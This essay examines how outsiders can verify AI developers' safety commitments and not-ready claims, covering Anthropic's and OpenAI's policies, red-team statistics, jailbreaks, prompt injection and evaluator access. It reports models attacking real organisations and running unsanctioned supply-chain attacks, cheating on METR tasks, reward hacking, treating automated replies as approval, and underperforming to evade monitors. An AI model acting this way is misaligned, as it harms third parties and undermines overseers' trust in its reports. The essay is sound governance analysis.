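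Anthropic can make more precise promises about its own work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes the original wording of a goal from February 2026. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic would have an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The promise included a test, a standard of comparison and a deadline. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and it had promised only to judge whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It also describes such goals as public aims, not hard commitments.

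A deadline is easier to meet when the promise sets no standard for the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Everyone will be able to see whether a document appears, but nobody has said what it must contain.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

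Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. A footnote allowed one exception, under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and make the case to the US government for regulation. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. It did turn some future ones, including security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry.

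Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the current text that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics replied that the old pledge had been clear and unconditional, and that if the company had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so. The footnote made the pledge not quite unconditional, but an option to lower the safeguards in one situation is much narrower than a promise to pause only if others do. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it, but accepted that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that Anthropic was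 responsible for that impression.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good. The critics' stronger point is that if a company drops a promise when keeping it looks likely to hurt the company, outsiders should expect it to treat its next promise the same way. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it was predictable that a pause would make it lose ground to them.

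The new conditional promises are weak in a different way, because they rely on other companies' claims being checkable. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" about its rivals' progress or "strong evidence" about their safeguards, and those rivals guard their secrets as carefully as it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. When it offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same, Tech Trenches called the offer a pledge that the company would never have to keep.

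The steps Amodei announced in November do not depend on what rivals do. But he presents them as voluntary, and Anthropic's policy allows such steps without requiring them. The company could therefore resume general releases at any time without breaking its policy.

### OpenAI's release conditions

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. A model that reached "High" in any of them needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it could be released, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

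One of those thresholds was numerical. OpenAI would treat self-improvement as Critical if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. The safeguards had no equivalent figure. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended whether they were sufficient, and the company's leaders decided.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm the facts first, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. This is more specific than a general right to amend, so a reader could hold OpenAI to each promise.

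The 2025 framework would not have helped anyone check the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because it set no pass mark for exceeding authority or misreporting work.

### Two weeks before a model may help to build the next

Amodei also promised in his essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. He calls the rule an experiment. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

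The wait is fixed at 14 days, but its starting point is unclear because developers can use a checkpoint before training ends, and they spend weeks on post-training. If the wait starts after pretraining, it may end before the model is good enough to be much help. If it starts after post-training, researchers could already have been using earlier checkpoints. "Advances the frontier" also needs a definition.

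The 14-day wait also sets research back by less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they do as much in 14 days with the previous model as they would in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same arithmetic would set research back by 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second.

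Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. There is a good argument for this, since researchers have to use a new model to find out what is wrong with it. The exemption also gives them a short head start with the company's best tool, much as early access to Mythos Preview gave defenders one.

The same work can advance both alignment and capabilities. A team might ask the new model why some agents ignore instructions, which is alignment research, but the answer would also help Anthropic build a more capable agent. As Tech Trenches objects, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as alignment research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but does not promise that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log.

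A log would make the rule much easier to check. Staff would record the purpose of every job on the new model before running it, and an embedded evaluator, an outsider working inside the company, would examine a random sample. If 5% of the jobs labelled as safety work were for something else, a random sample of 60 jobs with that label would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic already plans, in version 3.4 of its policy, to keep central logs of all critical development work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives embedded evaluators the role of verifying that companies keep their safety commitments. They can do this well only if the commitment specifies what counts as a breach.

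In June, Willison (2026) quoted a stricter rule from Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher. The company with the top-ranked model would not use that model for frontier AI work at all, while everyone else could. The rule would apply to whichever company an outside ranking placed first, so no company could choose when it became bound. Howard argued that the frontier could not advance under this rule. But a rival could use the leading model to build a better one, so the rule might change which company led without stopping progress. Howard was describing what a company that wanted a slowdown should do, not recommending one.

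### When breaking a promise is against the law

The law can turn a company's statement into a commitment, because a court decides whether the statement was false and the company pays if it was. A voluntary safety policy is generally not a contract with the public, so someone harmed by a model normally could not sue the developer just for breaking the policy.

A developer can also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate document for that law alongside its scaling policy. Anthropic says the policy should stay focused on catastrophic risks and need not cover every legal duty. A breach of the scaling policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic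 earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

A company can owe much larger sums under securities law. Anthropic's prospectus was part of the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The 26 October version ran to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage of the prospectus that Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic said the pretraining delay was due to its need to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights.

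Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false or misleading statement of material fact when it took effect. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Buyers do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

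The passage is therefore better evidence than the same words in an essay, because it describes a decision already made and was unwelcome news for investors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this risk to people it wanted to buy its shares. thezvi finds that the prospectus plays down how much the company would give up for safety.

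Outsiders can seldom check the company's reason for the delay, but a lawsuit might let them. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about a merger, the US Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for giving shareholders reasons they do not believe, if the statement also misleads shareholders about the deal itself. If a similar suit over the delay survived early motions to dismiss, the investors' lawyers could demand the memos in which Anthropic decided to wait.

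But investors can recover only for losses on their shares. Under Section 11, damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the buyer paid, capped at the offering price, and the company owes nothing for any part of the fall that it can show had another cause. If Anthropic had invented the delay, it would have been further ahead than investors believed, and they might have lost nothing, whereas concealing a real delay could have cost them a great deal. Securities law therefore does much more to discourage a company from hiding unreadiness than from inventing it.

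The passage also does not promise that pretraining will begin in January or that security will be adequate by then. If Anthropic had given an honest opinion that its security was good enough, it would not have been liable just for being wrong. The November essay was not part of the offering, so investors who sued over it would normally have to show that Amodei knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. People can use these rules to recover for harm done by a stolen model only if the harm also lowered the price of shares they owned.

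### Keeping a promise up to date

Anthropic has tried more rigid promises and found problems with them. It originally required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that its staff had used the extra time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one produced rushed work. Anthropic reported such a small breach because the promise was exact, but it responded by making the promise easier to keep.

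Tests also go out of date. Anthropic explains in its policy's changelog that it stopped specifying tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It had also required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. If it had kept that rule, it might have held back a model for no good reason.

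Engineers can also aim for a published threshold. They can train a classifier on conversations like those in the test until it scores 90%, even though it still misses attacks in another language. Keeping the test conversations secret and replacing some each month makes this harder, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time.

Even a fixed test that has become outdated is easier for outsiders to check than a judgement they cannot reproduce. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but admitted that such rulings had become "more subjective than we would like".

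Developers can commit in advance to how they will change a rule. Anthropic already does part of this by keeping old versions of its policy online and listing the changes in each new one. But the board only has to consult the trust before approving a change, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the change until the day it takes effect. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The timing alone doesn't prove that it changed the threshold to suit the model, because it issued five versions of the policy between February and July, and most releases in that period would have come soon after a change. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by publishing its assessment of the model under both the old and new wording.

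A developer could promise that whenever it loosens a rule for judging readiness, it will give 30 days' notice, name the people who approved the change, and finish any test already under way by the old rule. It could tighten a rule immediately, since it may have discovered a new danger, but would still have to publish the result under the old one. A developer looking for an excuse to wait could keep tightening its rules, so tightening is a risk for not-ready claims, even though advice about safety promises usually treats it as harmless.

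In the invented example, suppose the classifier scores 91% and the developer then raises the pass mark from 90% to 95% because the next model is more dangerous. The developer would have to announce that the classifier had passed the old test and failed the new one. Outsiders would then know that the developer had raised the standard and that the classifier had not got worse, and they could argue about whether the next model really was more dangerous.

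*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. A public record does not prevent this. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, anyone could compare the old text with the new, but the company announced the new version only on the day it took effect. With 30 days' notice, critics, employees and customers could at least have objected while the pledge was still in force. A forfeit would also have made it expensive to withdraw the pledge.

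## What can outside testing show?

A developer that names a test in advance still needs somebody to run it. Suppose it says its misuse classifiers are not ready because they let through more than its limit of 0.1% of attacks, and it asks an outside laboratory to check. The laboratory sends 100 requests for dangerous help, disguised as an attacker might disguise them, and four get past the classifiers.

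That is enough to confirm that the classifiers don't meet the standard. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 10%, and even the low end is far above the limit. If a classifier met the standard, four or more of the 100 attacks would succeed in fewer than one in 250,000 such tests. Even two successes would be strong evidence, because a classifier that lets through exactly 0.1% of attacks would let through two or more in only about one test in 200.

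If the laboratory makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, it can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. The classifiers might still let through 0.5% of attacks, five times the limit. When no attempt succeeds, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the laboratory needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out rates above 0.1%. If one attack succeeds, it needs about 4,700 attempts.

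A test this strict also fails many good classifiers. One that lets through 0.05% of attacks, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of stopping 3,000 in a row. One that lets through a tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. A developer that wanted to wait could therefore demand proof of adequacy and truthfully report that its classifiers had not passed. Outsiders should ask whether attacks got through at a rate above the limit, or whether testers have made too few attempts to tell.

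*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the same asymmetry between showing what a system can do and showing what nobody can make it do. Navaie's example is commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To confirm that by flying, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so they have to rely on what they know about how the parts fail. Navaie points out that AI developers have neither long accident records nor well-defined failure modes, and that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose model.

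### Real attackers don't attack at random

The figures above are valid only if the attempts are independent and representative of the attacks the classifiers will face. If the laboratory produced its 3,000 attempts by rewording 30 ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, it has effectively made only 30 attempts, and the true rate could be almost 10%.

Attackers also learn which requests the classifier blocks, change them, and share whatever works. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a system's safeguards across many requests) and said it worked against the best-defended systems. Once a jailbreak like that is in circulation, a classifier that had stopped 99.9% of earlier attacks might stop almost none.

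OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that include two kinds of attacker. One produces a fixed set of prompts. The other reads the model's answers and adjusts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

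OpenAI had its attackers write the fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, and the comparison overstates the new model's advantage. OpenAI acknowledges this and tried to make the test fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

The system card also shows how hard a 0.1% limit is to meet. OpenAI reports that its defence succeeded against 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The 0.21% that got through is about twice the limit in the example, and the attacks came from OpenAI's own automated system. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

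Whether a test finds a weakness also depends on the strength of the attacker. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately including a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, so its attempts alone would have made the network look secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

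Whether the test attacks are representative also matters when some succeed, though it matters less. If the laboratory employs expert attackers, four successes in 100 is a rate for experts, and the rate for everyone else may be below 0.1%. The developer's standard therefore has to state whose attacks count. But each of the four successes still exposes a weakness in the safeguard that other people can use once they know about it.

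### The developer chooses what to send

A failed test shows that the version the laboratory received is not ready, but the developer may still have had a better version or been able to fix this one.

Most outside testing is designed to catch developers that overstate how ready a system is. A developer that wants to release a model has good reason to send testers its best safeguards, but one that wants an excuse to wait would like the safeguards to fail. It could send last month's classifier, or raise the score at which the classifier flags a request so that fewer attacks trigger it. Suppose it has one classifier that lets through 4% of attacks and another that lets through 0.05%, and sends the first. The laboratory will test that classifier properly and report that it is unready. Another 10,000 attempts would measure its failure rate more precisely, but would not reveal that the developer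 has a better one.

An honest developer might also send an old version, for instance because the laboratory needed a few weeks to prepare, so a weak version does not prove bad faith. Several kinds of access would help the laboratory find out whether its version is weak.

The laboratory could choose the version itself. The developer would list every classifier it had saved in the past three months, with its own scores, and the laboratory would pick one or more. The developer could still leave a good version off the list, and the laboratory would need a way to confirm that the file it tested was the one it had picked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that repeating a developer's own test may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that this is often difficult to achieve.

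Testers should also try the system with its safeguards on and off. Suppose 80 of 100 attacks succeed with the safeguard classifiers off and four succeed with them on. The classifiers are stopping 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is useful but not enough. If 79 attacks succeed instead of four, the classifiers are stopping almost none, and the laboratory should check that the developer has connected them properly before agreeing that they are not ready.

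With enough access, the laboratory could also change the classifier's settings. If a stricter setting stopped all but 0.1% of attacks without flagging too many harmless conversations, the developer could have met its standard in an afternoon. This is probably the strongest evidence a test can give that a developer could have fixed the problem. A test can't show that the developer couldn't have fixed it, because a month of engineering might still fix a fault that remains at every setting the laboratory tries.

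Logs of the developer's earlier tests would show some of what a single test misses. If the share of attacks getting through had fallen from 6% in September to 0.2% in November, and the laboratory then measured 4%, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. The logs would also help outsiders check the claim of progress, which a single test can do little to verify.

Finally, outsiders need to know how hard the developer has tried to draw out the model's abilities, and with what tools. This matters most when a developer says a model is too dangerous to release, because a tester with less time and money will often underestimate what the model can do. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the abilities it measures. It said that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model might each have improved the results of the Zero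 Energy test. If a developer shares its own best results and the tools that produced them, testers can check whether they get similar scores. A large gap would suggest that the testers have a weaker version of the model or have set it up badly.

Testers' mistakes can make a system look either more or less capable than it is. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an error in a router let the models in the Zero Energy test reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test was easier than AISI had intended. AISI also ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the results, like those for Mythos Preview, don't show how well the safeguards work.

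A model may also perform below its ability in a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this without being detected when it was pushed to evade its monitors.

### How often did GPT-6 Astra attack without being asked?

On 28 September, the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority, AISI published a test of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same kind of fault. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which AISI ran before the model's release. The researchers designed it after AI agents had attacked real organisations in several incidents, one of which occurred during AISI's own testing.

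AISI used an AI model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each scenario, Astra had to break into a particular machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Astra usually started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. It appeared to have internet access, but another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that would normally block such attacks to measure Astra's own behavior.

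Astra sometimes stopped attacking the machine directly and tried a supply-chain attack instead, which neither the instructions nor the summary had suggested. It found a program that the target used, opened accounts under false identities, and offered the program's maintainers a contribution containing malicious code, sometimes after sending them harmless ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never completed one. The true rates may be higher, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to open an account.

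Five runs of one scenario are not independent, since a scenario that produces the behavior once will probably produce it again. At worst, all five runs of every scenario would turn out the same way, and AISI would in effect have 100 observations instead of 500. The 95% interval would then run from about 20% to 39% for Astra and from about 2% to 13% for Sol. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

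Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack outsiders, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This fits OpenAI's account of the accident at AISI, in which nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. A developer could reasonably conclude either that clear instructions remove most of the problem or that a model which still attacks strangers in 8% of such runs, after being plainly told not to, isn't ready to work alone.

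In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra would therefore look like the most careful of the three models if testers counted requests for permission, but the least careful if they counted attacks.

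Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main weakness of their test. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes went ahead on the grounds that they weren't. It seemed to do this more than the older models, which may account for part of the increase. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence was wrong. For example, it once decided that a file's fingerprint was fake after miscounting its 64 characters as 63.

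OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. Its system card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results may both be correct, because OpenAI measured ordinary work, while AISI measured what the model did when it had a hard target, had failed repeatedly and seemed to have an easy way to cheat. A developer could cite either set of results, depending on whether it wanted to show that Astra was ready or that it was not.

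AISI's test shows outsiders can measure the fault OpenAI cited when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had supplied that model, the institute could have run it through the same scenarios and published a third rate alongside 29.2% and 6.3%. A much higher rate would have supported OpenAI's claim about the condition. But OpenAI would still have chosen which version of GPT-6.1 to send.

### One model, scored three ways

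Testers and developers may agree on the version, the tasks and the limits but still disagree about how to score the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks.

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours.

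Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to discover the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
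| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Suppose a developer's rule is that a model with a horizon above 50 hours needs stronger safeguards before release. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model is ready, because even the top of the interval is below 50 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the model is not ready, and if it excludes the cheating, the result is unclear. All three results come from the same attempts, so anyone who chooses the scoring rule after the test can in effect decide whether the model is ready.

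The right way to score cheating depends on what the result is for. A customer who wants honest work should count it as failure. Someone worried about hacking might not, because a model that breaks into its examiner's files has displayed a dangerous skill. But stealing the answer to a 200-hour task doesn't show that the model could have done the task. METR had settled its usual method before it tested Sol, which protects against choosing a rule to suit the result, but it still got a number it wouldn't rely on.

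METR's own test of Sol did not give a clear answer, so METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's figures. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

AISI has the same difficulty. It has found cheating in all its tests of cyber abilities, and its staff read the transcripts by hand to make sure cheating doesn't inflate its published results. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught, but it cannot count any cases it missed.

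METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR said it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. If a developer reports half as many failures as last month, it is therefore hard to tell from test results alone whether it fixed the other half or trained the model to conceal them.

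OpenAI gave METR unusually good access: the final version of the model, a less restricted version, the model's unedited reasoning, and instructions for running it with OpenAI's own software. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR says it understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it says their review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer that claimed its system was not ready could use such a right to suppress a finding that the system was ready.

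### What may a developer claim if nobody can see the evidence?

Some researchers want the strength of a claim to depend on how much of its evidence others can inspect. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and distinguish three levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** The authors release enough for anyone to repeat the test, including the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. The claim gets full credit.
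- **Controlled.** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors inspect the evidence. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** The authors cannot show the evidence even in confidence. They may still mention the result as background, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the tests justify a release.

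They call the reduction "right-scaling" a claim. Authors would also list every safety claim in the paper and state what might make each one uncertain, including changes between model versions and the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities. Reviewers would check whether the evidence needed the secrecy the authors requested.

Navaie proposes a broader code of eight principles for safety research, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. The code would make claims easier for others to check, though it would not certify any system as safe. Researchers seldom check each other's claims now, and in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could still be as high as 27.8%, by the same reasoning that applies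 to a safeguard that survives ten attacks. Navaie also graded the papers alone, though a larger study with a second grader is under way.

Neither proposal would bind Amodei's essay, but regulators and journalists could apply the same scale to it. Anthropic's claim that the classifiers fall short would be at the controlled level if the company published their scores and showed the test conversations to a confidential panel. If it showed the conversations to nobody, the claim would be at the restricted level. Readers could then accept that Anthropic had decided to wait, without treating the shortfall as established.

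Extending the idea to not-ready claims is risky. Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly want to stop developers from using hidden evidence to justify a release, so discounting those claims too heavily usually leads to more caution. Discounting a warning too heavily may instead lead people to ignore a real danger, perhaps one so serious that the developer can't safely show the evidence even to a panel.

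How much outside testing a claim needs may depend on what the developer wants to do with it. A developer can hold back its own product without anyone's permission, so an unsupported statement is enough for that. If it also wants rivals to slow down or a legislature to change a law, it is asking other people to give something up, and they can fairly ask that someone they trust inspect the evidence first.

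## What if the developer says the system is not ready to be tested?

So far the laboratory has had a system to test, even if the developer chose the version. A developer can also say that it is too early for outsiders to test anything. This can prevent any outside result from being produced, whereas a company in Dye's model can only hide a result.

The developer may have a good reason, because a test describes only one version of a model and models change quickly during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier checkpoint, because the model had learned to collect rewards without doing its tasks. A laboratory that had tested a checkpoint from those three days would have reported on a version that Anthropic had discarded. But a model is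 nearly always changing before its release, so a developer can give this reason at almost any time before then.

A developer may also want to finish a safeguard before it is tested. Expert attackers are scarce, and finding holes the engineers already know about wastes their time. Yet early attacks often help to finish the safeguard. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, unpublished versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the classifiers. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and also found new vulnerabilities. An unfinished safeguard is therefore a better reason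 to keep early results confidential than to refuse the test.

The third reason, an unsafe test environment, is the hardest to dismiss, because testers often run a model without its safeguards and the test itself can hurt people. But a developer can also easily abuse this reason if it alone decides when the environment is safe enough.

### Anthropic's halt of July 2026

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The six runs used an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The instructions stated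 that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Outsiders could confirm a good deal of this. Irregular took part in the review and began its own investigation. The victims could compare Anthropic's account with their logs, although the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, for which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic proposed letting METR see all the transcripts, but at the end of August that review was still only planned. Without it, outsiders had to rely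 on Anthropic and Irregular for the claim that the other 141,000 runs contained no further breaches.

The halt was harder to see. Outside evaluators knew whether they had lost access, but the public depended on Anthropic's two posts, which don't quite agree. In July the company wrote that it had stopped "all cyber evaluations". In August it wrote that it had paused external evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, internal ones. Readers can't tell whether external evaluations of released models stopped too.

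Before evaluators could test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards again, Anthropic asked them to commit to several practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), by default without internet access, and verify its configuration before every evaluation.
- First have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it.
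- Tell the model what it may and may not touch, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model leaves its permitted scope.

These conditions fit the faults that Anthropic had described, and an evaluator could meet most of them on its own. For tests that need the internet, however, Anthropic would first work out with the evaluator whether they could reliably catch and stop a model that strayed, which gives Anthropic more room to refuse. Anthropic also published the conditions late. Its July post set none for resuming, and it announced them in the August post, when external testing had already resumed. An evaluator that had secured its environment by 10 August therefore had no published rule to cite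 when asking for its access back.

Anthropic did not say which day testing resumed. Reuters reported on 31 August that testing had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Gizmodo wrote that the post did not say when the external pause would end. The post now says that external evaluations have resumed, so either Gizmodo overlooked that sentence or Anthropic added it later.

The internal pause seems to have been shorter. If so, Anthropic could for a while measure the hacking abilities of its unreleased models when outsiders could not. Anthropic explained this by saying that the breaches had happened in a third party's environment. That was a good reason to keep the models out of such environments, but the outside evaluators could perhaps have run their tests in Anthropic's own repaired environment. They would have given up some independence, because Anthropic would have controlled the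 machines and could have seen the tasks.

Still, Anthropic probably did not invent the reason. It halted only cyber evaluations, where the breaches had occurred. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. Anthropic would not have needed to interrupt its own training if it had only wanted to keep testers out.

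### Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "experimental" release

Google's case in 2025 was different because the public already had the model. Google said the model card, its name for a system card, was not yet due.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", without a model card, and within days offers it to all its free users |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, explains the missing card |
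| 16 April | Google publishes a short card, which does not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds details of its safety tests and mentions "third-party external testers" without naming them |
| 29 August | An open letter from 60 British parliamentarians accuses Google of breaking its promises |

These dates come from TIME and from a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter. Doshi said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it publishes the card. She added that Google had already run its safety tests.

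That would be a reasonable policy for a model used by a few thousand volunteers, but Google had given this one to hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to get the model into more hands as soon as possible. If the tests were complete, Google could have published the results without waiting for feedback. PauseAI describes the version released with the card in April as essentially the same as the experimental one, which, if accurate, weakens the possible objection that the final model would differ from the one Google had tested.

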